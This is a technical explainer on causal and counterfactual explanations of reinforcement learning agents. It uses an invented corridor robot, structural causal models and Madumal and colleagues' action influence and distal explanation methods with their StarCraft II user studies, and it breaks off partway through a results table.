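# Causal and counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents' decisions

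## What it means to explain an agent's action causally

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Training usually produces a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs an action, with no explanation. A causal explanation identifies something without which the agent would have acted differently or had a different outcome. This may be a feature of the situation, an earlier decision, or a part of the network. A counterfactual explanation describes an alternative case in which the action or outcome does change. These definitions come from older work on the mathematics of causal models, much of it by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and on the philosophy of what counts as an answer to a "why" question.

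People want causal explanations mostly for practical reasons. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) lists robotaxis that learned to brake too hard near cyclists and three warehouse robots that collided and started a large fire. Engineers facing such a failure want to know whether the agent lacked information, met a situation unlike its training, or did what its rewards encouraged.

### Decision processes and the corridor robot

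Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a numerical reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent maps what it observes to an action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

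G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Most environments involve chance, so training aims for a high expected return, the average over everything that might happen. Many algorithms also estimate an action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Action values rank the available actions but don't explain why one ranks above another.

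The corridor robot, an invented example, delivers parcels across a building by one of two routes. The long route always returns 7. The short route returns 10 on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the robot slips with probability 0.8 and gets 0, so the expected return is 0.2 × 10 = 2. During training, a warning lamp was lit exactly when the floor was wet, and the trained policy depends only on the lamp. The robot takes the long route when the lamp is lit and the short route when it is dark. This policy is optimal as long as the lamp matches the floor. One wet morning, the lamp is lit, the robot takes the long route, and someone asks why.

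That question concerns a single action. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, distinguishes explanations of a single action from explanations of a sequence of interactions and of a whole policy. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 105 papers on single actions, 192 on policies and only 11 on trajectories (recorded episodes). They also argue that some puzzling behavior can't be seen in a single action. If a music recommender plays the same song for 10% of all requests, each choice may be unremarkable on its own, and only the frequency needs explaining.

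### Structural causal models

To say what would change if something else changed, one needs a model with causes in it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define a structural causal model (SCM) by four ingredients:

- a set of variables inside the model;
- a set of background variables, the noise, which nobody observes and which the model leaves unexplained;
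- one equation for each inside variable, computing its value from its direct causes and its noise;
- a probability distribution over the noise.

The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to the variable it helps to compute. It contains less information than the equations because it shows which variables affect which others, but not how.

For the corridor robot, let W be 1 when the floor is wet, L be 1 when the lamp is lit, A be the route, and U be a random number between 0 and 1 standing for everything about the puddles and the wheels that decides whether the robot slips:

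- L := W
- A := long if L = 1, short if L = 0
- R := 7 if A is long; 10 if A is short and either W = 0 or U ≥ 0.8; otherwise 0

The arrows run from floor to lamp, from lamp to route, from route to return, and also directly from floor to return. The second equation is the policy. The same construction works for any MDP. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) write the next state as a function of state, action and noise, and the action as a function of state and a separate noise term. The policy is then one of the model's mechanisms, and an investigator can override it like any other.

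In technical terms, an intervention overrides a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it as replacing that variable's equation and leaving every other equation unchanged. The entry's example is a gas grill on which the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob set it, because changes pass only from causes to effects. Likewise, unscrewing the robot's lamp makes the robot take the short route but does not dry the floor.

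### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three kinds. Association questions are about what to expect after observing something. Intervention questions are about what would happen if one did something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, already observed, if something had been different. The three kinds of question can have different answers for the same system.

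Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference between association and intervention with a clinic that offers two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1. Patients' ages, U, are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 1 to everyone younger than 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. A patient recovers (Y = 1) if U < 0.4 − ΔX, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. X and Y are observed, but U, which affects both, is hidden.

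When Δ is 0.2, nobody on treatment 0 recovers in the clinic's records, because only the oldest patients get it. A quarter of those on treatment 1 recover, so treatment 1 looks better. But under an intervention that assigns treatments regardless of age, treatment 0 is better, with 40% of patients recovering compared with 20% on treatment 1.

The robot's logs are misleading in the same way. The short route returned 10 every time, because the robot took it only on dry days, while the long route returned 7. If half of all days are wet, forcing the robot to take the short route every day would return 6 on average, less than the long route. Anyone who explained the robot's detours from the logs alone would wrongly call them a mistake.

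Counterfactuals need one more step, because the case at hand has already happened and its outcome is evidence. Pearl's procedure has three stages, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise: work out which values of the background variables fit what happened.
2. Change the variable: replace its equation with the supposed value.
3. Recompute: run the equations again with the inferred noise.

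When Δ is 0.2, a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover has an age between 0.2 and 0.8. Under treatment 0, the patient would have recovered if their age was below 0.4. That covers a third of the range, so the chance that this patient would have recovered on treatment 0 is one in three. None of the patients on record who received treatment 0 recovered, while a patient picked at random would have a 40% chance of recovering on it.

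Sometimes the noise can be calculated exactly. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example where heart health is a weighted sum of exercise and one other attribute, plus a noise term ε for whatever is peculiar to the person. Subtracting the weighted sum from the person's recorded heart health gives ε. Recalculating with more exercise and the same ε then gives the heart health that person would have had if they had exercised more. In the clinic example, the recorded outcome only narrows the noise to a range, so the answer is still a probability.

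*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the same procedure answers all three kinds of question. Without the inference of noise, it answers a question about intervention, and without the change of variable, it answers one about association. It is easy to skip the inference by mistake. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, studied models that generate video of what a car's camera will see next. Developers often present these models as able to show what would have happened had the car driven differently. In one recorded drive, a red car emerges from a side street. A model given only the footage from before that moment and an instruction to accelerate produces a believable street with no red car. The video shows what might follow acceleration on a street like that one, but on this street the red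 car was coming, as a replay of the same simulated world under the new action confirmed. Both models tested in the study failed to match such replays.

An MDP has the same limitation. From its transition probabilities, we can tell that a robot on the short route slips on 80% of wet mornings, but not whether this morning was one of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that several different noise models can reproduce the same probabilities and still disagree about a counterfactual. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, also warns that the answers depend strongly on how the noise enters the equations. We can answer counterfactual questions about the corridor robot only because its equations are part of the example. Suppose the lamp's bulb has blown, and the robot crosses a wet floor by the short route, slips and gets 0. Because it slipped, U must have been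 below 0.8. Sending the robot down the short route again under identical conditions would therefore return 0, not the average of 2, whereas the long route would have returned 7.

### Fact and foil

A causal model contains too many causes to include in an explanation. The robot took the long route because the lamp was lit, its battery was charged and somebody had built a corridor there. Philosophers and psychologists have found that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid. P is called the fact and Q the foil. Oxygen helped to burn the barn down, as Rachum and colleagues note, but an owner who wonders why this barn burned and the neighbours' did not is looking for a cause the other barns lacked, such as a cigarette in the hay.

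The philosopher Peter Lipton worked out how the foil determines which cause explains an event. In Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and a failure to store food explains why India, rather than other countries, has one. Lipton's difference condition says that to explain P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of the foil. He offered this against David Lewis's proposal to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis explained his own visit to Monash University rather than Oxford by Monash's invitation. If Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would no longer explain the choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have brought him to Oxford, but it would fail the difference condition because Oxford's invitation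 would be a corresponding event.

With the long route as the fact and the short route as the foil, the condition rules out the robot's charged battery as an explanation, because the battery was also charged on short-route days. It does not rule out the lit lamp or, unfortunately, the wet floor, because the two always occurred together in training. Lipton lists several simultaneous differences among the questions a fuller account would have to answer, and this problem is common for agents trained on tidy data.

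Lipton also acknowledges a second difficulty. The condition is easy to apply when fact and foil both really happened, as with two barns. But the agent has often never taken the foil action in that state, so the foil's history has to be supplied some other way. Lipton observes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a nearby possible world, which nobody can observe. This is too pessimistic for an agent in a simulator, because one can restore the saved state, change a single thing and run the simulator again, as Zhang and colleagues did to get their replays. One still has to decide which thing to change.

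### Four things one can vary

One can intervene on the **action** by forcing the agent to do something else and measuring the return, which shows what the alternative would have led to. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a trained agent's actions and learn a simplified causal model of how these affect total reward. Their tests include pendulum control and robot table tennis. When the alternative can't be run, its outcome has to be predicted with a model of the environment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that a policy alone can't answer a "why not?" question. They use action influence models, which are causal graphs whose edges are labelled with the actions that activate them. For the corridor robot,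 the explanation is that on a wet floor the short route has an expected return of 2, compared with 7 for the long one.

That is a good justification of the robot's choice, but it is about the floor, and the policy has no access to the floor.

Intervening on **the state shown to the policy** means editing the agent's input while leaving the environment unchanged, to find out what the agent would have had to observe to act differently. The robot takes the short route whenever the lamp in its input is dark, even if the floor is wet, and the long route whenever the lamp is lit, even if the floor is dry. This settles what the difference condition left open. "Because the floor was wet" is still true in a sense, since a wet floor lights a working lamp and the lit lamp makes the robot take the long route. But that explanation misleads anyone trying to predict what the robot will do when the bulb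 fails.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) argues that explanations should cover more than state features, because an agent's goal, its preference among objectives, unexpected events and social expectations can also affect what it does. The thing to explain may also be a plan or an entire policy. In the paper's example, a self-driving taxi takes a longer route because its current goal is to collect another passenger. If the policy receives its goal as an input, one can change the goal and see whether the action changes, just as with a state feature. If the goal exists only in the rewards used for training, changing it requires retraining, which produces a different agent.

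Some causal explanations identify the past decision that led to an outcome. Tsirtsis and colleagues take a recorded episode, infer its noise, and search for the action sequence that would have given the best outcome while differing from the recorded one in at most k places. They tested this on data from cognitive behavioural therapy, where the decisions were about patients' treatment. *ACTER* (2024) applies a similar idea to trained agents. Its rationale is that an altered state shows how things should have looked but not which actions would have led there. For the morning when the bulb blew, the explanation is that the robot would have earned a return of 7 instead of 0 if it had taken the long route. If either of two decisions would have been enough to cause an accident, changing only one would not have prevented it, so identifying the causes requires a formal definition of actual cause.

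**An internal activation** is the value that a unit or layer of the network takes on a given input. Overwriting it tests which parts of the computation produce the action. If one unit in the robot's network carries the lamp signal, setting that unit to the value it has when the lamp is dark would make the robot take the short route while the lamp is still on. Explanations fitted to behaviour don't address which parts of the computation produce the action. *CausalXRL* (2026), which learns causal graphs from recorded runs of trained agents, describes the graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour, not as a recovery of its neural computations. Claiming that the whole network carries out a simpler causal model requires a causal abstraction, which is a mapping under which the network and the simpler model respond to interventions in the same way.

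## Explaining actions with a causal model of the environment

One way to explain an agent's choice is to trace the action's effects. Madumal and colleagues proposed a method for doing this, which later papers have repeatedly extended and criticised. They start from the psychological premise that people use causal models of the world to account for new events, and expect a machine's explanation to resemble one a person would give. An agent's explanation should therefore also be a causal chain, from the action through the things it changes to the reward. For the details, they drew on evidence that explanations of actions work best when they mention a goal, and on Lim and colleagues' 2009 finding that users of automated systems ask "why?" and "why not?" more than anything else.

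This argument is about which explanations people find easy to follow. Whether a particular chain is correct depends on the causal graph and the data used to quantify its relationships.

### One equation per variable and action

An action influence model is a structural causal model whose arrows are labeled with actions, so a variable X has a separate equation for each action A that affects it. Each equation, F_{X,A}, computes X from its direct causes when the agent takes action A. The reward variables are those with no outgoing arrows.

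For the corridor robot, with W equal to 1 when the floor is wet, the average return R needs two equations:

- under the long route, R = 7
- under the short route, R = 10 − 8W

The arrow from floor to return applies only when the agent takes the short route. The first section's model contained the same information in a single equation, with the route as one of its inputs. Splitting that equation by action makes it easier to see which influences depend on the action. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* that the result amounts to a set of ordinary causal models, one for each action. This works only if the number of actions is finite.

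Madumal and colleagues' main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train soldiers and try to destroy the opponent. They reduced the game to nine variables and four actions, which Puiutta and Veith (2020) list in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The variables are the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S) and barracks (B), the enemy's location, the number (Aₙ), health and location of the agent's units, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed (D_u and D_b). The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers or attack. Supply depots and barracks affect how many units the agent has, but only when it trains soldiers, so the equation for Aₙ under that action has S and B as inputs. D_u and D_b are the reward variables.

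### Answering "why?" and "why not?"

To answer "why action A?", the method fills in the graph with the current value of every state variable. It then finds the arrows labelled A and follows the graph from there to the rewards. The **complete explanation** is every variable on that path, with its value. For building a supply depot, the path is S → Aₙ → D_u and D_b, meaning that more depots allow more units, which destroy more of the enemy.

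In a large graph, such a path could overwhelm the listener. The **minimally complete explanation** therefore keeps only the two ends of the path: the variable that the action changes directly, and the reward variables with their immediate causes. The first variable gives the immediate reason for the action. The rewards represent the goal, and their immediate causes describe it in terms of the game, because a listener would learn little from the rewards alone. The supply-depot path is so short that nothing drops out. Ideally, what to leave out would depend on what the listener already knows, but Madumal and colleagues assume that the listener knows nothing about the agent's causal model.

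"Why not action B?" calls for a **contrastive explanation**. Here the method relies on Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, which restates Lipton's difference condition in terms of structural causal models. Miller separates "why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "why P but Q?", where Q really happened on another occasion. Action influence models address only "rather than" questions. The procedure has four steps:

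1. Build the minimally complete explanation for the action the agent took, using the current values.
2. For the foil, keep the current values of the variables that come before the action in the graph, and compute everything after it with the equations.
3. Build the minimally complete explanation for the foil from those values.
4. Report only the variables whose values differ.

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The causal chain for the foil, building barracks, is B → Aₙ → D_u and D_b. The number of supply depots differs between the two cases, with S = 1 in the actual case and S = 3 in the counterfactual one. A text template turns this difference into the answer that building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

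Two parts of this sensible-sounding answer are odd. The words "more desirable" rest on an assumption that the agent picks the best action, not on a predicted difference in reward, since the only difference in the example is in S. It is also unclear where the value 3 comes from. S is not on the barracks chain, so building barracks can't have raised the number of depots from 1 to 3.

Madumal and colleagues describe the counterfactual values as the optimal conditions under which the agent would choose the foil, which is the most likely reading. On that reading, an agent with three depots would build barracks next, while an agent with one still needs depots. This is useful, but the user learns only what would have had to be true for the agent to build barracks, not what building them would have led to.

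### Fitting the equations

Someone has to draw the graph by hand, which Saulières and Madumal and colleagues themselves name as the method's weakness. Once the graph exists, the equations can come from data. The agents in question are model-free, meaning that they learn which actions pay off without learning the rules of the environment. But training leaves behind a long record of states and actions, and each equation becomes a regression on that record. For the number of units when the agent trains soldiers, the linear version is

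Aₙ = β₀ + β₁S + β₂B

The fitting procedure goes through the record in batches of 5,000 steps and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the prediction error. Decision trees or small neural networks can replace the linear equations where the relationships are nonlinear. Madumal and colleagues want an approximation good enough to explain particular decisions. They don't claim to recover the true dynamics, and accept that the equations may be wrong and still help the user.

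Using the training record helps because it includes actions that the finished agent avoids. As long as the bulb works, the finished corridor robot never takes the short route on a wet floor, so no regression on its logs could recover the −8 in its equation. During training, the robot would have tried that route in the wet and slipped.

Even with varied data, a regression coefficient measures a causal effect only if no omitted variable affects both the predictor and the outcome. Time is an obvious candidate in a strategy game, because depots, barracks and soldiers all tend to accumulate as the game goes on. Two of these counts would rise together even if neither affected the other. The nine StarCraft II variables do not include time, but *CausalXRL*, which learns graphs for a simpler game of the same type, includes elapsed time during training to account for this.

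### Is the "counterfactual" a counterfactual?

Madumal and colleagues use the term "counterfactual" for the values computed for the foil. But *Patterns, predictions, and actions* defines a counterfactual in a structural causal model by the three steps from the first section (infer the noise, change the variable, recompute), rather than treating them as one way to estimate it.

The action influence model carries out two of the three steps. It changes the action by switching to the foil's equations, and it recomputes what follows by running them forward. But it never infers the noise, and instead sets every state variable to its observed value. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges that this in effect makes the noise variables irrelevant. After the foil action, the fitted equations return averages over whatever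 noise occurred in the training record, so the result is a prediction about an intervention in the current state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls simulations that skip the inference "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

How much this matters depends on what the actual outcome reveals. On the wet morning when the lamp worked, the corridor robot took the long route, so the outcome gave no information about whether it would have slipped on the short one. The three-step procedure and the regression both give the short route an expected return of 2.

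Suppose the bulb has blown, and the robot safely crosses a wet floor on the short route. At full speed it slips whenever the hidden number U is below 0.8, so U must have been at least 0.8. Suppose the robot could also have driven at half speed, slipping only when U is below 0.4 and earning 8 if it arrived. That morning it would certainly have arrived, so the counterfactual return is 8. An action influence model would give the average return for half speed on wet floors, 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

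A user who asks "why not B?" at the moment of decision usually does so before the outcome is known. To justify a choice in advance, the right thing to compute is a prediction about an intervention. StarCraft II complicates this because players see only part of the map. Earlier events in a game are evidence about the enemy's hidden forces, and an average over past games ignores any of that evidence that the nine variables don't capture.

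The missing step, inferring the noise, would be easy to compute with linear equations and additive noise, because it is then just a subtraction, as in the first section's example of exercise and heart health. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) describes it as the most computationally demanding step in general, because it means running the model backwards from outcomes to causes.

Using a separate equation for each action creates a harder problem. Suppose the equation for training soldiers predicts eight units and the agent ends up with ten. To say how many it would have had after building barracks instead, we must decide whether to add the same surplus of two to the barracks equation's prediction. We can't learn this from data, because the agent never takes both actions in the same situation.

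The value S = 3 fits a backtracking counterfactual, which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts with the standard kind. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equations unchanged and supposes that the background conditions were different. "With three depots, the agent would have built barracks" has this form, since nobody forces the agent to do anything. But we would need the agent's policy to know that it would have built barracks, and the action influence model doesn't contain that policy.

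### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues checked their models by task prediction, which here means using the fitted equations to predict the agent's next action. The algorithm runs every equation on the current state and compares each predicted value with the variable's actual value. It finds the variable with the largest gap and predicts the action attached to it. The reasoning is that an agent trying to follow the optimal policy will take the action that most reduces the gap between actual and predicted values.

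The corridor robot starts with a return of 0. On a wet floor, the equations predict a return of 7 for the long route and 2 for the short one, so the algorithm picks the long route. On a dry floor, they predict 7 and 10, so it picks the short one. These picks match the robot's choices until the bulb blows on a wet day. The algorithm then still picks the long route, but the robot takes the short one, because the equations describe the environment and not the policy.

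Madumal and colleagues tested the algorithm on six agents trained with various methods. The table gives the percentage of actions it predicted correctly over 100 episodes, for three ways of fitting the equations.

| Environment | State variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
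| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

Puiutta and Veith call this accuracy reasonable, while Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, call it poor. Each description fits some rows. Accuracy is highest in StarCraft II, which Madumal and colleagues attribute to its clear causal structure. It is lowest in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, because the robot's actions are continuous forces and the model needs a finite list of actions. In most environments, neural networks are only slightly more accurate than linear regression, and they take longer to fit (3.33 seconds against 0.144 for StarCraft II).

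The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent takes its most common action. With two actions, as in CartPole, random guessing would be right half the time, and an agent that mostly repeats one action is even easier to predict. A wrong prediction could mean that the equations are bad, that the agent is not playing optimally, or that the variable with the largest gap is just the one measured in the largest units.

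*CausalXRL* objects more fundamentally to using such models for strategy games. It leaves them out of its comparison because many units act at once on both sides, so a change in the state of the game may not correspond to any single action. It also finds some of the labelled arrows uninformative. If attacking units can only attack, an arrow from them to the enemy's base appears whenever they are destroying the base, which a viewer can see by watching the game. The StarCraft II model avoids the first problem by reducing the agent's options to four broad actions, but it leaves the details of play unexplained.

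### What people learned from the explanations

Madumal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people. Of the 13 methods that Puiutta and Veith reviewed, only five came with an evaluation of how satisfying or useful users found them. Three of those five, including Madumal and colleagues' method, also offered contrastive explanations.

The study recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them equally into four groups. One group watched the agent play StarCraft II without explanations. Another got "relevant variable" explanations, an older method whose answers take the form "action A is likely to increase variable P". The other two got explanations from an action influence model, one from an abstract version with four actions and the other from a detailed version that split those actions into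 smaller ones.

Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action, receiving a sentence and the relevant part of the graph. Finally, they watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action after each. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, for a maximum of 16. Four of the new clips could be explained by a chain participants had already seen, with different values, while the other four required combining chains.

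Mean scores were 10.90 with abstract causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed ones, 8.97 with relevant variables and 8.53 with no explanation. The abstract explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed explanations did not differ significantly from any other condition (p = 0.097 against no explanation). More causal detail therefore brought no measurable benefit, which is consistent with the argument for leaving detail out of explanations.

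Someone who answered "I don't know" eight times would have scored 8, barely less than the group without explanations. Madumal and colleagues therefore rescored the answers with no points for "I don't know", and the means hardly changed. With this scoring, people with abstract causal explanations predicted about 68% of the actions correctly and people without explanations about 53%, a difference of a little over one clip in eight. The comparison with relevant variables is less certain, since its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points.

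Participants' opinions of the explanations were less clear-cut. They rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but not as significantly better for understanding. Compared with no explanation, the abstract causal explanations scored significantly higher only for sufficient detail. None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable, safe) differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If it was a weak player, the explanations may have worked as they should even though they left trust unchanged.

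Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that self-reported ratings can't show whether an explanation works, so by their standards it was a good decision to measure predictions as well as opinions. But they also note that the next action may be easy to guess, and that in a task with hundreds or thousands of actions, correctly predicting one is weak evidence that someone understands the longer plan. StarCraft II adds another problem, because an explanation that teaches people how the game works will help them predict any competent player. A higher score therefore need not mean that they understood this agent.

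The follow-up study gives some indication of how far the result carries over. It had 90 participants and three scenarios built on StarCraft II, with four predictions per person in each scenario. In the scenario closest to the original, people given explanations from an action influence model got 53% of predictions right, compared with 38% for people given no explanations (p = 0.019, or 0.056 on a different test). The larger study found the same gain of 15 percentage points.

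The scores were 71% and 62% in a rescue mission, and 50% and 46% in a task where participants worked with the agent and had to choose their own next move. Scores were higher with the explanations in both tasks, but neither difference was significant. The collaborative task depended on anticipating what the agent would need later, and the chains in an action influence model don't include the agent's later actions.

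## Adding the agent's policy and its later actions to causal explanations

An action influence model leaves out the policy that made the choice and the later actions that the choice was a step towards, both of which a user may want to know about. In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the follow-up to the StarCraft II study, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) try to add both. They object that their own earlier explanations show what makes an action worth taking but leave out how the agent came to select it. In an earlier draft, they gave the more practical reason that the equations predicted the agent's actions poorly.

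The objection matters most when the agent makes a mistake. For example, the corridor robot takes the short route on a wet floor because the lamp's bulb has blown. A model of the environment can't explain this choice, because the short route was not a good idea. The dark lamp explains the choice only to someone who knows how the policy uses the lamp.

### How people explain an agent's behaviour

The case for including later actions comes from explanations that people wrote. Thirty participants watched agents play StarCraft II. Some got only a description of the agent's behaviour, some got an older kind of explanation based on states and actions, and some got explanations from an action influence model. Each participant then explained eight new pieces of behaviour in their own words, producing 240 explanations in total.

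The researchers tagged the concepts in these texts with nine codes. Actions and features of the game came up most often. The third most common code was "temporal", which marked references to what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so it could then train soldiers. Madumal and colleagues also checked 11 earlier explanation methods, including their own, and found none that covered future actions.

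They interpret these references as **opportunity chains**, a concept from the psychologists Denis Hilton and John McClure in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of the social science, lists this as one of five kinds of causal chain. In another kind, the unfolding chain, the early event strongly constrains the later one rather than just enabling it. The review uses "distal" for the early event, but Madumal and colleagues use it for the future action that depends most on the present one. When the agent builds barracks, the distal action is training marines (the game's basic soldiers), which is impossible without barracks.

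The 240 explanations are better evidence that people mention the future than that they think in opportunity chains. "It will attack next" is about the future, but doesn't imply that anything enables the attack. Many participants had just read explanations of the agent, which may have influenced their wording. Still, "it wants barracks so that it can train soldiers" is a natural way to talk. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) calls such explanations teleological. Its example is that Mary opens the fridge to get milk. The paper suggests that these explanations may work well for people who already think of a machine as having goals.

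### A tree that imitates the agent

Madumal and colleagues represent the policy with a decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no questions about the state leads to a leaf that names an action. They train this surrogate policy on the states and actions recorded while the agent was learning. To keep the tree readable, they limit it to as many leaves as the agent has actions, so the StarCraft II tree has four leaves and three questions.

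Two of those questions are whether the agent has five units or fewer and whether it has more than two barracks. If both answers are yes, the tree selects building a supply depot. If only the first is yes, it selects building barracks.

To answer "why build a supply depot?", the method goes through three steps:

1. Follow the tree to the supply-depot leaf and collect the variables on the way, here the numbers of units and barracks.
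2. Keep only the variables that are also on the action's causal chain. That chain runs from depots to units to destroyed enemies, so the number of units stays and the number of barracks goes.
3. Add the reward variables as the goal.

The resulting answer is that the agent has four units and its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues justify the second step by saying that a tree's path can contain variables that are causally irrelevant to the action. But although the number of barracks is irrelevant to what a supply depot does, it is relevant to the choice, because with two barracks the tree would have chosen differently. The filter would be even more damaging for the corridor robot, because it would delete the correct reason for the robot's choice. A tree trained on the robot's behaviour needs to test only whether the lamp is lit, but the lamp is not on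 the causal chain from route to return, since choosing a route doesn't affect it.

To answer "why not build barracks?", the method searches for a slightly different state in which the tree would choose to build them. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. The algorithm starts with the question nearest the leaf, which tests the number of barracks. It changes that number from 3 to 1.99, just past the threshold, and runs the tree again, which now chooses barracks. The number of barracks is on the causal chain for building barracks, so this time it passes the filter, and the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99.

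A player can only have a whole number of barracks, so a user who saw 1.99 would probably conclude that the agent needed to have only one. Exactly two would have been enough, because the tree tests whether there are more than two. Even so, this method improves on the earlier one, which reported conditions for choosing barracks without modeling how the agent chooses.

### Predicting the later action

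Madumal and colleagues predict the distal action with a small recurrent neural network that has a hidden layer of 10 units. They train it on sequences of states and actions that end in one of the last actions of a causal chain, such as attacking. The network learns to predict the next action in the chain and its expected cumulative reward. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it belongs to the same causal chain as the current action.

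Suppose the agent has ten units and trains a marine, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The two methods give these answers, slightly reworded:

| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Causal (action influence model) | Training a marine is more desirable, because it gives the agent more units and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. |
| Distal | The agent has fewer units than the optimal 18, so training a marine is more desirable, because it enables an attack and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. |

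The distal answer adds a later action and the number 18. That number is puzzling because the method's calculation contrasts the actual 10 units with a counterfactual 5 and does not use 18. Perhaps the tree switches from training to attacking at 18. If so, the number would help explain why the agent did not attack, but the user did not ask about that.

The network also cannot establish that one action enables another. It learns which actions tend to follow which, and the claim that one depends on the other comes from the hand-drawn graph. One could test that claim by blocking the first action and checking whether the second was still possible. By this test, building barracks would enable marines, but adding an eleventh marine probably would not enable an attack, since the agent could already attack with ten.

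### Accuracy of the surrogate

Madumal and colleagues measured how often the tree chose the same action as the agent over 100 episodes after training. The table compares the small tree with the most accurate of the three kinds of equation from the earlier method, and with a tree with no size limit. All figures are percentages.

| Environment | Best equations | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
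| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The small tree predicts the agent's actions more accurately than the equations in every environment, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar but by less than one in LunarLander. The comparison favors the tree, because it learned directly from those actions, whereas Madumal and colleagues fitted the equations to the environment.

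More surprisingly, the small tree loses little accuracy. In StarCraft II, it is 11 points more accurate than the unlimited tree, probably because a tree that grows until it fits every training example also fits noise. The training record makes this worse because it includes actions the agent took before it had learned to play, which are poor examples of the finished policy.

Limiting the tree to one leaf per action also means it can give only one set of conditions for each action, even if the agent builds supply depots for different reasons at different times. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains much larger trees, with about 1,800 leaves per agent when a path can contain up to 15 questions and about 4,200 when it can contain up to 20. A person could still read a single path, but not the whole tree.

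### Did the distal explanations help people?

In the 90-person study, every participant saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation (none, causal or distal). The order and the pairings varied, so that 30 people saw each combination. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal | p, distal against causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
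| Adversarial | 38 | 50 or 53 | 60 | 0.297 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 | 0.095 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 | <0.001 |

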